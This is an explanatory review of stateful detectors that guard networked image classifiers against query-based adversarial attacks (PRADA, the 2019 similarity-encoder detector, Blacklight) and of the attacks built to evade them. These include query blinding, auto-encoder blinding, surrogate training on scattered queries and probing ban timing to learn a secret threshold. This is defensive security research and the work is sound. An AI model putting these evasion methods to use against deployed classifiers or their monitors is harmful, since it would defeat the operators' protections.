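# Stateful detection of black-box attacks on classifiers, and the attacks that evade it

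## How query-based attacks work and why their queries resemble one another

Stateful detection defends machine-learning classifiers that people reach over a network, such as a service that names the object in an uploaded photograph. The operator records past queries and compares each new one with them. If a new query is too close to earlier ones, the operator treats it as a sign that somebody is building an *adversarial example*, an input changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice but that the classifier mislabels. The defence relies on the fact that most attackers find an adversarial example by sending one picture over and over with small alterations.

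*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019), which proposed the first such detector, gives the usual definition of an adversarial input. Given a classifier f, a natural input x and a measure of distance, a second input x′ is adversarial if f gives it a different label from x and its distance from x is less than a number ε, called the perturbation budget. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a common budget is 0.05 on the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ distance), which is about 13 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale of an ordinary image file. Other attacks use the straight-line distance over all pixels together (ℓ2). An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if it must produce a particular one, which is usually harder.

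An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the gradient, the direction in pixel space along which the wrong label's score rises fastest. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. In a score-based attack, the attacker reads the probabilities that the model assigns to its classes. In a hard-label attack, which many papers call decision-based, the attacker gets only the top label. The label is much less informative than the probabilities, because almost any small change to an image leaves it unchanged, and the attacker then learns almost nothing from the query.

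### Estimating a gradient

The obvious way to recover a gradient from scores is to nudge each pixel up and down and watch the probability move. On a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels that takes 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries for one gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, nudge all the pixels at once instead, in random directions, by a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). The attacker draws a noise image u, sends x + σu and x − σu, and notes the difference between the two probabilities. After n such pairs the estimate is

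g = 1/(2nσ) · Σᵢ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

where P is the probability of the wanted class and σ sets the size of the noise.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, both at 0.50, and P is 0.100 there. Let σ be 0.001 and let the two directions be (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first pair of queries returns 0.102 and 0.098, and the second returns 0.104 and 0.096. The differences are 0.004 and 0.008, so the sum is 0.004 × (1, 1) + 0.008 × (1, −1) = (0.012, −0.004). Dividing by 2 × 2 × 0.001 gives (3, −1), so the attack brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. It uses only the signs, moves each pixel by a fixed step (0.01 in the paper), clips whatever exceeds the budget, and begins again from (0.51, 0.49). The estimate is exact here because the two directions are perpendicular and the probabilities change linearly. On a real image, with 268,203 pixel values and a few dozen noise draws,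 the estimate is rough, but an attacker can still use it to raise P.

Ilyas and colleagues set σ to 0.001 and used 50 queries to estimate each gradient. Against a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their targeted attack succeeded on 99.2% of images within a budget of 0.05, with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 rounds. Within a round, the 50 images typically differ from the current one by a quarter of a brightness level per pixel, so sampling around a point fills the query record with near-duplicates. The step between rounds is also small, though ten times larger per pixel.

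The same method needs far more queries when the classifier returns only labels. Ilyas and colleagues replaced the missing probability with an estimate, made by sending 50 slightly noisy copies of an image and averaging how well the target label does across them. With their settings, one gradient takes 50 × 50 = 2,500 queries, each a near-copy of a near-copy, and the median number of queries per attack rose to 2.7 million.

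### Following the boundary

The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), tackles the hard-label problem by starting with an image that already has a wrong label, however little it looks like the original, and moving it towards the original. The starting image can be random noise for an untargeted attack, or any picture of the target class for a targeted one. Each round begins with a random step that keeps the distance to the original constant. If the label is still wrong, the attack takes a small step towards the original and queries the classifier again. It discards any step that makes the image lose its wrong label.

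The attack tunes the sideways step so that about half of the tries keep the wrong label, which indicates that the boundary between right and wrong labels is roughly flat at that scale. Both step lengths are fractions of the remaining distance, so the queries grow more alike as the walk goes on. Early in a targeted attack, the queries resemble the starting picture, a Dalmatian in one of the paper's examples, and hardly resemble the tiger cat the attacker is working toward. A detector therefore has to check whether each query is close to the ones just before it, because looking only for copies of the final image would miss these early queries.

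Most of the Boundary Attack's rejected steps go to waste. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, put them to use, in a loop with these steps:

1. A binary search finds the boundary. The attack mixes the wrong-label image with the original half and half, asks for the label, keeps the half of the line that contains the change of label, and repeats.
2. From the boundary point the attack sends copies with a little random noise, 100 of them in the first round and more later. It averages the noise directions, counting +1 for those that gave a wrong label and −1 for the rest. The result, after a correction for an uneven split, estimates the gradient direction.
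3. It moves along that direction, starting with a long step and halving the step until the label is wrong, and returns to the binary search.

The binary search has to come first because, away from the boundary, every noisy copy gets the same label and the average is meaningless. The search also produces nearly identical queries. For a 224 by 224 colour image, it takes 26 halvings to reach the paper's tolerance for ℓ2 attacks, and the last two queries differ by less than one sixty-millionth of the distance between the two images the search starts from.

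The gradient step also uses queries that are close together, because wider sampling can make its estimate less accurate. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that the cosine of the angle between the expected estimate and the true gradient is at least 1 − 9L²δ²d²/(8‖∇S‖²). Here δ is the radius of the noise, d the number of pixel values, L a bound on how fast the gradient changes, and ‖∇S‖ the gradient's length. Doubling the radius quadruples the error that the theorem allows. This is a worst-case bound, so an attacker who samples more widely may well lose less accuracy than it permits. How much less matters a great deal for any detector that relies on queries being close together.

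On an ImageNet classifier, the untargeted HopSkipJump attack reached a median largest pixel change of 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000. The older Boundary Attack's median was 0.234 after 5,000 queries. If no pixel may change by more than 0.05, HopSkipJump therefore needs between 1,000 and 5,000 queries to succeed on a typical image. The median for its targeted version was still 0.091 after 20,000 queries. The introduction to the HopSkipJump paper also notes that a service might treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud, which would filter out the less efficient attacks.

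### Random search

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that uses the classifier's scores but doesn't estimate a gradient. The ℓ∞ version first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each lighter or darker than the original by the full perturbation budget. It then picks a square at a random position, sets the pixels inside to their original values plus or minus the budget, and sends the result to the classifier. If the true class's score has fallen relative to the highest score among the other classes, the attack keeps the change; otherwise it discards it. It then tries another square. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. If the first ones cover 5% of a 224 by 224 image, their side falls from 50 pixels to 3, and each late query differs from the best image so far in 9 pixels out of 50,176. These small steps produce near-duplicate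 queries even though the attack doesn't sample a cloud of noisy copies around an image.

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, applied random search to the hard-label setting. They observed that while attacks such as HopSkipJump estimate a gradient, their queries don't improve the adversarial image. SurFree doesn't estimate gradients. It starts from a boundary point at distance D from the original, draws a random direction perpendicular to the segment joining the two, and tries points on the circle that has this segment as its diameter. A point at angle θ lies at distance D·cos θ from the original, so a success at 30 degrees cuts the distance by 13%, and one at 10 degrees by only 1.5%. The attack therefore tries large angles first, on both sides. If none gives a wrong label, it drops the direction. If one does, a binary search refines the angle, and the queries in this search are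 close together, as they are in HopSkipJump's own search for the boundary.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) sort the common attacks by these steps in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*. The table follows their classification, in which the Boundary Attack's move towards the original counts as locating the boundary.

| Attack | Needs | Samples around a point | Takes a small step | Locates the boundary |
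|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | scores | yes | yes | no |
| Square Attack | scores | no | yes | no |
| Boundary Attack | label | no | yes | yes |
| HopSkipJump | label | yes | yes | yes |
| SurFree | label | no | yes | yes |

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, go further and call the resemblance an invariant. They argue that the attacker must submit at least two images that are close together, because the finished adversarial example must lie within the budget of the original. This holds only if the attacker sends the original, or something near it, to the target. Anyone searching on the target does so in practice, but the budget alone does not require it. The budget also does not determine how close the intermediate queries must be. NES's designers chose its noise level of 0.001 without a detector to evade, and the 2023 attacks that learn from a detector's refusals exploit the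 freedom to choose how far apart the queries are.

### How many queries an attack takes

The number of queries an attack needs has fallen steeply. According to Maho and colleagues, the first score-based attacks on ImageNet took hundreds of thousands of queries per image, and by 2020 the best took fewer than a thousand. Hard-label attacks followed, needing roughly ten times as many queries, and fell from about a million in 2017 to tens of thousands and then a few thousand. SurFree was designed to need a few hundred to a thousand. The figure of a million comes from running the Boundary Attack to convergence, which took 1.2 million model calls on one ImageNet network. Brendel and colleagues point out that making the change too small to see takes far fewer calls. In the Dalmatian example, about 10,000 calls removed every visible trace of the dog.

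*ADBA* (2024) presents a hard-label attack that compares two candidate directions by testing both at the same distance from the original. It bases that distance on the median of the distances at which boundaries usually lie, and reports beating four leading rivals on six ImageNet models with few queries. It is safer to assume that a current attack needs hundreds of queries than tens of thousands, and even hundreds may be too many. Fewer queries give a detector fewer chances to catch the attack, but they do not by themselves make the remaining queries less alike.

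### The parts of a stateful detector

Every detector in this line of work sits in front of the classifier and has the same components, which Feng and colleagues describe in general terms. A *feature extractor* turns each incoming query into a compact description. Raw pixels work poorly for this because a slight rotation changes most of them even though the image looks the same. The first detector used a neural network that maps similar-looking images to nearby points, and Blacklight uses a set of hashes. The *query store* holds the descriptions of past queries, either separately for each account or in one pool for all users. Its capacity is finite, so the operator must occasionally discard old entries or empty it.

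A *similarity procedure* measures the distance between the new description and those in the store. It may use the single nearest entry or average over several of the nearest, which prevents one accidental match from triggering detection. If the distance is below a *threshold*, the query counts as a collision. Setting the threshold is the operator's main decision. A low threshold lets attackers evade detection with slightly more varied queries, while a high one flags honest users who upload two photographs of the same scene.

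The last component is the *action*. The operator can ban the account, which makes the attacker find a new one, or can refuse the query and withhold its label. Refusal works whichever account the query came from, provided that the store covers all users. With either action, the attacker can see that the detector reacted, and so learns something about where the threshold lies.

### Catching an attack and catching its queries

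An attack is a sequence of hundreds or thousands of queries, so saying that a detector caught an attack is ambiguous. Li and colleagues distinguish two measures. The attack detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags at least once before they succeed. Detection coverage is the share of an attack's queries that the detector flags.

A detector that flags every fiftieth query in a 10,000-query attack has an attack detection rate of 100%, but the classifier still answers the other 9,800 queries normally. An attacker who moves to a new account after each ban can continue from the half-finished image and complete the attack using 200 accounts. If the detector instead flagged 90% of the queries and refused them, the attacker would get only 1,000 answers, too few for many of the attacks above. In their own tests, Li and colleagues found that the 2019 detector flagged less than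 2% of queries and Blacklight more than 90% against every attack they tried except the Boundary Attack.

Which measure matters depends on how hard it is to open an account. Chen, Carlini and Wagner assumed that opening one takes a credit card, a phone number or a fee, so they judged their detector by how many accounts an attacker would lose. On that assumption, 200 bans may be enough to deter an attacker. Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker has plenty of Sybil accounts (many accounts run by one person), so a ban matters little. High coverage is also useful because the operator does not know the attacker's budget and so cannot tell which query in a sequence is the finished adversarial example. A detector that misses most queries will probably miss that one too.

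### Attacks that never search on the target

Unlike the attacks above, a transfer attack does not search for an adversarial example by querying the target. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model for the same task, uses its gradients to compute an adversarial example, and sends the result to the target once. Adversarial examples often work on other models too, even models trained on different data. Because the target receives only one image, with no near neighbours in the store, Chen, Carlini and Wagner state that their approach cannot detect such attacks. They propose combining it with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples made on other models.

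How much this gap matters depends on how well the examples transfer, and reported results vary widely. Brendel and colleagues cite success rates of up to 100% in certain scenarios when the attacker combines several substitute models. Ilyas and colleagues cite an attack on the commercial service Clarifai in which only 18% of the targeted examples transferred. *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks* (2024) replaces the usual substitute classifier with a generative model and claims markedly higher success with examples crafted in a single attempt. The attacker may still have to query the target beforehand for labels to train the substitute, but those queries can be spread over many different pictures, so a detector that looks for near-copies has no basis for flagging them.

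Some attacks combine queries to the target with a substitute model. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright describe a variant of the Boundary Attack that takes its search directions partly from a substitute's gradient and needs far fewer queries to the target. A stateful detector still receives those queries, but it has fewer of them to compare.

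## 2019: the first detector, built on a similarity encoder

Judging a client by the distances between its queries began with research on model theft. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) aimed to detect model extraction, in which an attacker queries a model and trains a substitute on its answers. The attacker can use the substitute instead of paying for the original, or use it for transfer attacks. The extraction attacks of the time used mostly synthetic queries, made, for example, by moving each of a few natural images a fixed step along a gradient of the partly trained substitute.

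PRADA keeps a separate record for each client. For every new query, it computes the pixel distance to the nearest stored query with the same label. Once it has more than 100 of these distances, it uses the Shapiro-Wilk test to check whether they follow a normal distribution. The test measures the fit with a statistic W between 0 and 1, and PRADA raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold. Juuti and colleagues expected honest queries to pass because distances between random points in a bounded space are nearly normally distributed. Synthetic queries tend to fail because the attacker's fixed step produces a spike in the distribution.

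On a handwritten-digit classifier, with the threshold at 0.96, PRADA detected two such attacks after 120 and 130 queries, soon after the synthetic queries began, and raised no false alarms. It did worse on a traffic-sign classifier. At a threshold of 0.87, it missed one attack because the attack's large steps happened to produce distances typical of natural images. At 0.94, it detected that attack after 440 queries but also raised many false alarms when a simulated user sent successive pictures of one sign from an approaching car.

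Juuti and colleagues also worked out how to evade their own detector. A thief can mix in dummy queries whose distances fill out the bell curve, which takes three to ten extra queries for each useful one. They calculated this from the distances alone, and the simple methods they tried for making actual images with the right distances failed. A thief can also split the queries among many clients. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) and *HODA* (2021), two later papers on model theft, point out that a thief who sends only natural photographs from public collections never creates the artificial pattern that PRADA looks for.

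Juuti and colleagues suggested that a similar record might also catch attacks that search for an adversarial example. Chen, Carlini and Wagner built a detector for that purpose, but they thought PRADA's method was too easy to evade. Rotating an image slightly changes the pixel distance a great deal, and an attacker can add dummy queries to evade a test based only on the shape of a distribution. The objection about rotation is stronger, since anybody can rotate an image, while good dummy queries proved hard to make. Their experiments compared their detector with a simplified version that used pixel distance, not with PRADA itself. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) still credits Chen, Carlini and Wagner with introducing stateful detection, although Juuti and colleagues had already called PRADA a stateful defence.

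### The encoder and the threshold

The detector of Chen and colleagues replaces pixel distance with distance between encodings. A similarity encoder, a small neural network, turns each image into 256 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. Training should put an image and a slightly altered copy of it close together and two unrelated images far apart. The loss, which training tries to make small, has one term for each aim:

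L = ‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² + max(0, m² − ‖eⱼ − eₙ‖²)

Here eᵢ and eₚ are the encodings of a training image and its altered copy, eⱼ and eₙ are the encodings of two different images, and m is a margin, which Chen and colleagues set to √10. If a copy lies at distance 1 from its original, the first term is 1. If two different images lie at distance 2, the second term is 10 − 4 = 6. At distance 4 the second term is zero because the images are already further apart than the margin, so training does not push them further apart.

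Chen and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. They trained the network to classify these photographs, then replaced its last layer with one that outputs the encoding and trained the network further with the loss above. They made the altered copies in eight ways: two kinds of random noise, shifting, rotating, cropping, and changes to the brightness, contrast and scale of the pixel values. An encoding has a twelfth as many numbers as the image, and the operator can store it instead of the user's picture.

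For each new query the detector then does the following:

1. It encodes the query and finds the 50 nearest encodings in the same account's history.
2. It averages the 50 distances and compares the average with a threshold.
3. If the average is lower, it reports an attack and clears the history. The operator cancels the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker cannot easily tell which query gave the attack away.

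Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if one user sent them all in random order. They admit that this false positive rate may be too high in practice. The threshold also depends on the number of neighbours. With only a few, a chance resemblance between legitimate images pulls the average distance down, so the threshold must be low. At the 0.1% rate, the threshold rises steeply up to about 50 neighbours and only slightly after that. A higher threshold helps the defender by forcing the attacker to spread the queries more widely. But with 50 neighbours, every new account can send 50 queries before the detector can flag any.

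### One detection for every 51 queries

Chen and colleagues first ran the unmodified NES and Boundary Attack against a CIFAR-10 classifier that had 92% accuracy and returned only labels. Each attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label within a perturbation budget of 0.05, and both always succeeded eventually. NES took 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections, and the Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries and triggered 288. An attacker who loses an account at each detection would therefore need thousands of accounts to make one adversarial image with NES, and nearly 300 with the Boundary Attack.

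Dividing the queries by 51 gives 6,376 for NES and 288.6 for the Boundary Attack, so both attacks triggered one detection for every 51 queries. This is the highest rate the design allows, because each detection clears the history and the detector must store 50 more queries before it can test the next one. Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.detectors.black.similarity_detector* (2019), an implementation of the same detector, stores queries without testing them until it has enough neighbours, and clears the store whenever it detects an attack.

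In these two experiments, the number of detections depends only on the length of the attack. It shows that the queries were close enough to trigger the detector every time it could react, but not how much closer they were than necessary. The detector can flag at most one query in 51, or 1.96%, which also explains why Li and colleagues measured detection coverage of less than 2% when they compared it with Blacklight. This limit makes the detector nearly useless for refusing individual queries. If the operator instead bans the account after each detection, clearing the history does no harm, because the attacker's next account would start with an empty history anyway.

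The ceiling also means that a shorter attack uses up fewer accounts, even if the attacker makes no effort to hide. An attack of 1,000 queries can trigger at most 19 detections, and later hard-label attacks came close to needing that few queries.

### Query blinding

Chen and colleagues then designed attacks against their own detector. The simplest change was to spread the queries out. NES normally samples labels within a radius of 0.001 around a point, which gives an average pixel distance of 0.032 from the point to its 50 nearest samples. With a radius of 0.064, the average distance rose to 2.32 and the attack still worked reasonably well. They also cut the number of labels sampled at each point from 50 to 2. The Boundary Attack, however, stopped converging when they made its steps large enough to escape detection.

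Their more general method, *query blinding*, lets the attacker estimate the classifier's answer for an image x without sending x. A blinding function turns x into one or more altered images, which the attacker sends instead. A revealing function then estimates the answer for x from the classifier's answers to the altered images. In most of the experiments, the attacker sends one altered image and assumes that x has the same label. The name comes from blind signatures in cryptography, where someone signs a message without seeing its content.

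Ordinary image edits make convenient blinding functions. Adding 0.05 to every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image moves it by 0.05 × √3,072 = 2.77 in straight-line distance, but the picture looks almost the same and usually keeps its label. Chen and colleagues tried the eight alterations they had used to train the encoder, each adjusted to move the image by 2.32 on average. Changing the brightness worked best, with NES succeeding on 55% of images, with 13,500 queries and 264 detections. NES succeeded on 7% of images with rotation, 1% with uniform noise and none with Gaussian noise.

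Detections fell from 6,377 to 264 because the attack sampled 2 labels at each point instead of 50, and so used fewer queries. The detector can flag at most one attack per 51 queries, or about 265 in 13,500 queries, so the attack was still detected at almost the maximum rate. The smaller sample also makes the attack fail more often. When the attacker changed the scale of the pixel values, for example, NES succeeded on 27% of images with 2 labels per point and on 83% with 50, but the larger sample raised the number of detections from 246 to 6,614.

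At this level of distortion the encoder had no advantage over plain pixel distance, which gave 263 detections for the brightness attack. At the same 0.1% false positive rate, the threshold on pixel distance is about 5.07, well above the 2.32 that the edits add. Chen and colleagues therefore strengthened the edits until they moved the image by 5.10. The encoder still detected these attacks as often as its design allowed, with 481 detections for brightness, 504 for scale and 375 for contrast. Pixel distance gave 60, 88 and 85. The encoder therefore gave 4.4 to 8 times as many detections, while Chen and colleagues state 6 to 8 times.

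These comparisons favour the encoder, because its training had taught it to ignore exactly these edits. An attacker is free to choose changes that the encoder has never met, and the *auto-encoder attack* does so by learning its own blinding function. An auto-encoder is normally a network that reproduces its input. Here the network, α, also receives a random input r and should return a different version of the image for each r. Its training loss is

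ℓ(x) = H(f(α(x; r)), f(x)) − c · min(‖α(x; r₁) − α(x; r₂)‖², d²)

The first term, a cross-entropy H, grows when the classifier f makes different predictions for the altered image and the original. The second rewards distance between two altered versions of the same image, up to a limit d. Chen and colleagues set c to 1 and chose d = 10, because smaller values did not fool the detector enough and larger ones changed the classifier's predictions. They trained the network against a separate classifier that they built from a tenth of the training data, so that training would not need access to the target.

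With this blinding function, NES succeeded on 76% of images using 13,400 queries and triggered 97 detections, or one for every 138 queries. It was the first attack to trigger clearly fewer detections than the ceiling, which would have been 263 for that many queries. Against the pixel version of the detector, it triggered 12. Chen and colleagues suggested that a future attacker could do better by training the auto-encoder to fool a substitute similarity encoder, but did not try this.

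Random blinding occasionally produces two images that are close together, and the risk grows with the number of queries. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by having the attacker compare each candidate with the earlier queries before sending it, and draw another if it was too close to any of them. They also tried generating many candidates in advance and picking a large set in which no two were close, which yielded about twice as many usable queries on average. Both checks used pixel distance in place of the secret encoder. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticised detectors that judge one query at a time because an attacker can choose each query to stay just outside the threshold.

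The Boundary Attack gained less from blinding. Changes in brightness interfered with how it tunes its step size, so the steps shrank too soon and the attack succeeded on only 2% of images. With the auto-encoder, it succeeded on 61% and was detected 240 times over 34,200 queries.

### A substitute trained on scattered queries

Both attacks still have to sample around a point. The *hybrid surrogate attack* avoids this by querying the target only on widely scattered images and running the search on a separate network. The attacker makes many copies of the original image with strong noise, so that they are far enough apart to escape detection, and queries the target for their labels. The attacker also makes copies with very slight noise, but doesn't send them and assumes they have the same label as the original. A small network trained on both sets imitates the target near this image, and the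 attacker uses it for a transfer attack on the target.

This attack used 8,192 queries and triggered 82 detections, about half the maximum. It succeeded on only 14% of images, even though Chen and colleagues had told the attacker how far apart the noisy copies needed to be. It worked only in an easier form, with the classifier's second choice for the image as the target class, because random noise rarely produced examples of an arbitrary class. At 14% success, an attacker who moves on to another image after each failure would lose about 590 accounts for each adversarial example. The detection counts for NES and the Boundary Attack also leave out the accounts lost in failed runs.

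The table compares the main results with the maximum number of detections the design allows, which is the number of queries divided by 51. Small differences come from rounding.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Detections | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 6,376 |
| NES, brightness, moderate change | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 265 |
| NES, brightness, stronger change | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 480 |
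| NES, auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 263 |
| Boundary Attack, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 289 |
| Boundary Attack, brightness | 2% | 24,100 | 473 | 473 |
| Boundary Attack, auto-encoder | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | 671 |
| Hybrid surrogate attack | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 161 |

The detector cannot catch transfer attacks, so Chen and colleagues also tested it on a classifier hardened by ensemble adversarial training. The hybrid attack's success rate fell to 5%. The success rate of ordinary transfer attacks using a simple one-step method fell from 73.8% to 14.4%, close to the hardened classifier's 14.6% error rate on unaltered images. Hardening had nearly doubled that error rate from 7.8%, so honest users would get more wrong labels. The Boundary Attack still succeeded on 95% of images, with 391 detections.

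Neither defence helps against an attacker who will accept any mistake. A classifier with 92% accuracy mislabels about one image in 13, so the attacker can send ordinary photographs until the classifier gets one wrong.

### Accounts, waiting time and money

Chen and colleagues' claim that their detector makes attacks impractical depends on the assumptions that accounts are costly, the encoder stays secret, and the classifier returns only labels. Besides counting the accounts an attacker would lose, they calculated what it would take to avoid detection altogether with a single account. For this they gave the attacker the unrealistic advantage of knowing in advance which queries the detector would flag.

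If the operator stores each query for 100 hours, the attacker can wait for the history to expire before each query that would trigger a detection. The best attack, NES with the auto-encoder, has 97 such queries, so the attacker waits 9,700 hours, or about 404 days. If the operator stores the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can replace them by sending 10,000 random images before each of these queries, which takes about 970,000 queries in total. At the price Google's image service then charged, 1.50 dollars per thousand queries, one adversarial image costs about 1,500 dollars, compared with about 20 dollars without the detector.

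The defender's costs are small by comparison. A user who sent 1,800 queries a minute, the most Google allowed, without pause would fill the 100-hour history with 10.8 million encodings. These would take up 5.5 gigabytes and cost 14 cents a month to store at Google's prices.

The figure of 1,500 dollars is convincing only if the attacker uses only one account. Replacing a banned account may be much cheaper. Chen and colleagues suggest requiring a phone number as one barrier, and the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports what it costs to get round it. In the year to July 2025, an SMS verification for a fake account cost on average 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 4.93 dollars in Japan. At the American price, 97 verifications cost about 25 dollars. Some attempts fail, but even at the 21% success rate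 of one large supplier for fake American Facebook accounts, the total would be about 120 dollars. These prices don't cover services that also require a valid payment card, which would be harder to cheat.

Recent cases of model theft suggest that a determined organisation can get a very large number of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training data from its language model, Claude. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes companies that spread their requests over several providers so that no single provider can detect the pattern. These campaigns show that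 an operator can't rely on bans alone to stop a rich attacker. However, they were well funded and sought a valuable product, so they don't show what somebody who wants one mislabelled photograph would pay.

### What a cancelled account reveals

The second assumption is that the attacker doesn't know the encoder. An attacker who had the encoder's weights could compute images that keep their label but whose encodings are far apart. The service never returns an encoding or a distance, so the attacker learns only whether and when it cancels an account. An attacker could send 51 images from a new account and see whether the service cancels it after the last one, but that test yields only one bit of information.

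Chen and colleagues calculated how to do better. The attacker first sends 50 images and then continues with images that each have about a 1 in 18 chance of triggering a ban. On average the ban comes after 18 more, and its exact position says more than a plain yes or no. With p = 1/18, the information in that position is

[−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] / p ≈ 0.31 × 18 ≈ 5.6 bits

for about 68 queries. This is the best rate per query. An attacker with plenty of queries but few accounts could learn more from each account by sending images that trigger a ban less often, because the ban could then fall at many more positions.

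The operator can limit the leak by delaying each ban until the account's query count reaches the next power of two. If nobody sends more than 2²⁰ queries, about a million, a ban can happen at 21 possible moments, so its timing reveals at most log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits. The delay also gives attackers extra queries, which might halve the number of accounts they need. If each step is instead 10% above the last, the timing reveals at most 6.7 bits and attackers get at most 10% more queries. The best attack would still need about 88 accounts.

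Chen and colleagues concluded that learning the encoder this way would take thousands of accounts, since training a substitute usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. This is a reasonable estimate for copying the whole encoder, but an attacker may only need to know how far apart two queries must be to pass. Halving the range of possible values seven times locates this distance to within 1% of the starting range, and each halving takes one yes-or-no answer, or a few if chance affects the result.

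The attacks of 2023 used this approach. According to the University of Michigan, one of them, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), first probes the defence and uses its responses to infer how it detects similarity. Feng and colleagues found that such methods need only a few accounts to evade the defence.

### Probabilities instead of labels

The third assumption matters because probabilities allow a much better form of blinding. Chen and colleagues describe the attack in an appendix. To learn the probabilities at x, the attacker picks a random direction r and sends two images, one at distance d from x along r and the other slightly further out, at d + ε. If the answers are y₀ and y₁, the estimate for x is

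y₀ + (d/ε) · (y₀ − y₁)

Suppose d is 1 and ε is 0.1, and the probability of some class is 0.30 at the first image and 0.29 at the second. The probability fell by 0.01 over the distance of 0.1 between the two images, so the attacker assumes that it fell ten times as much over the distance of 1 between x and the first image, and estimates the probability at x as 0.30 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.40. The estimate is good if the classifier behaves almost linearly over that distance, as neural networks often do. Averaging over several directions improves it.

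The two images in a pair are close together, but the detector averages the distances to 50 neighbours, so one close neighbour hardly lowers the average. Images from different pairs lie in different random directions, which are nearly perpendicular in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so these images are about 1.4 times d apart. Chen and colleagues report, without giving figures, that this kind of blinding let the score-based version of NES succeed against their detector. They therefore claimed security only for services that return just a label.

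## 2020 to 2022: detection by hashes and a shared query store

Chen and colleagues' 2019 detector deters an attacker only if accounts are expensive. Li and colleagues designed *Blacklight*, first posted in June 2020 and last revised in June 2022, for an attacker who can always open another account. In their example, the 2019 detector flagged 6 of an attack's 328 queries, but the attacker switched to a new account after each ban and still got the 322 answers the attack needed. An attacker who knows that bans come after about 50 queries can avoid them by sending 30 from each account.

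Blacklight differs from the 2019 detector in two main ways. It keeps a single store for all users, so it compares a query from a new account with everything the attacker sent from the old ones. It also refuses each flagged query instead of banning the account. A ban does little to stop an attacker who switches accounts, but it is a heavy penalty for an honest user flagged by mistake. With refusal, that user loses only one answer. Li and colleagues considered sending misleading answers to flagged queries but decided against it because it takes more computation and record-keeping, and the operator would have to make sure that no false answer was accidentally right. Refusal works only if the detector flags most of the attack's queries.

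A shared store grows much faster than a record for one account, and the older detectors are too slow to search it. With a million CIFAR-10 images in the store, the 2019 detector took 12 seconds per query and PRADA took 3.4 seconds, while the classifier needed 50 milliseconds. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare the raw pixels of one ImageNet picture with those of a million others.

Perceptual hashes, which services already use to find copies of known images, would be fast enough. They change little when somebody edits an image, but they also match different photographs of the same object. One common perceptual hash, dhash, flagged more than 10% of the benign photographs in a test on Flickr pictures. Li and colleagues therefore wanted a hash that matches only when two images are almost identical.

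### From an image to a fingerprint

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values from 0 to 255. Blacklight turns them into a fingerprint and checks it as follows:

1. It adds a secret random number, the salt, to each value, starts again from zero at 255, divides by 50 and rounds down. In symbols, a value x with salt s becomes ⌊((x + s) mod 255) / 50⌋.
2. It writes the rows of the image one after another in a single line and slides a window of 20 values along it, one value at a time. This gives 3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053 overlapping windows.
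3. It applies a one-way hash function, such as SHA-3, to each window together with another secret salt. Each window yields one very large number.
4. It sorts the 3,053 numbers and keeps the 50 highest as the fingerprint.
5. It looks for a stored fingerprint that shares more than 25 of these 50 numbers. If there is one, it refuses the query.

The first step, quantisation, can make small changes disappear. A value of 120 with a salt of 37 gives a sum of 157, which becomes 3. If the attacker raises the value to 125, the sum is 162 and the result is still 3. With the same salt, raising a value from 160 to 165 takes the sum from 197 to 202 and changes the result from 3 to 4. An attacker who doesn't know the salt can't tell which values are close to such a boundary. Quantisation affects only the fingerprint, and the classifier still receives the original image.

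Hashing has the opposite effect, because two windows get the same hash only if all 20 quantised values match, and a difference in a single value gives them unrelated hashes. Each value lies in up to 20 windows, so one value that crosses a quantisation boundary changes up to 20 of the 3,053 hashes. The secret salts prevent an attacker who has a copy of the software from computing an image's fingerprint before sending the image.

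Keeping the 50 highest hashes gives a sample that looks random but follows the same rule for every image, so two identical images share all 50. If Blacklight instead drew 50 hashes at random for each image, two identical images would share fewer than one on average (50 × 50 / 3,053 ≈ 0.8).

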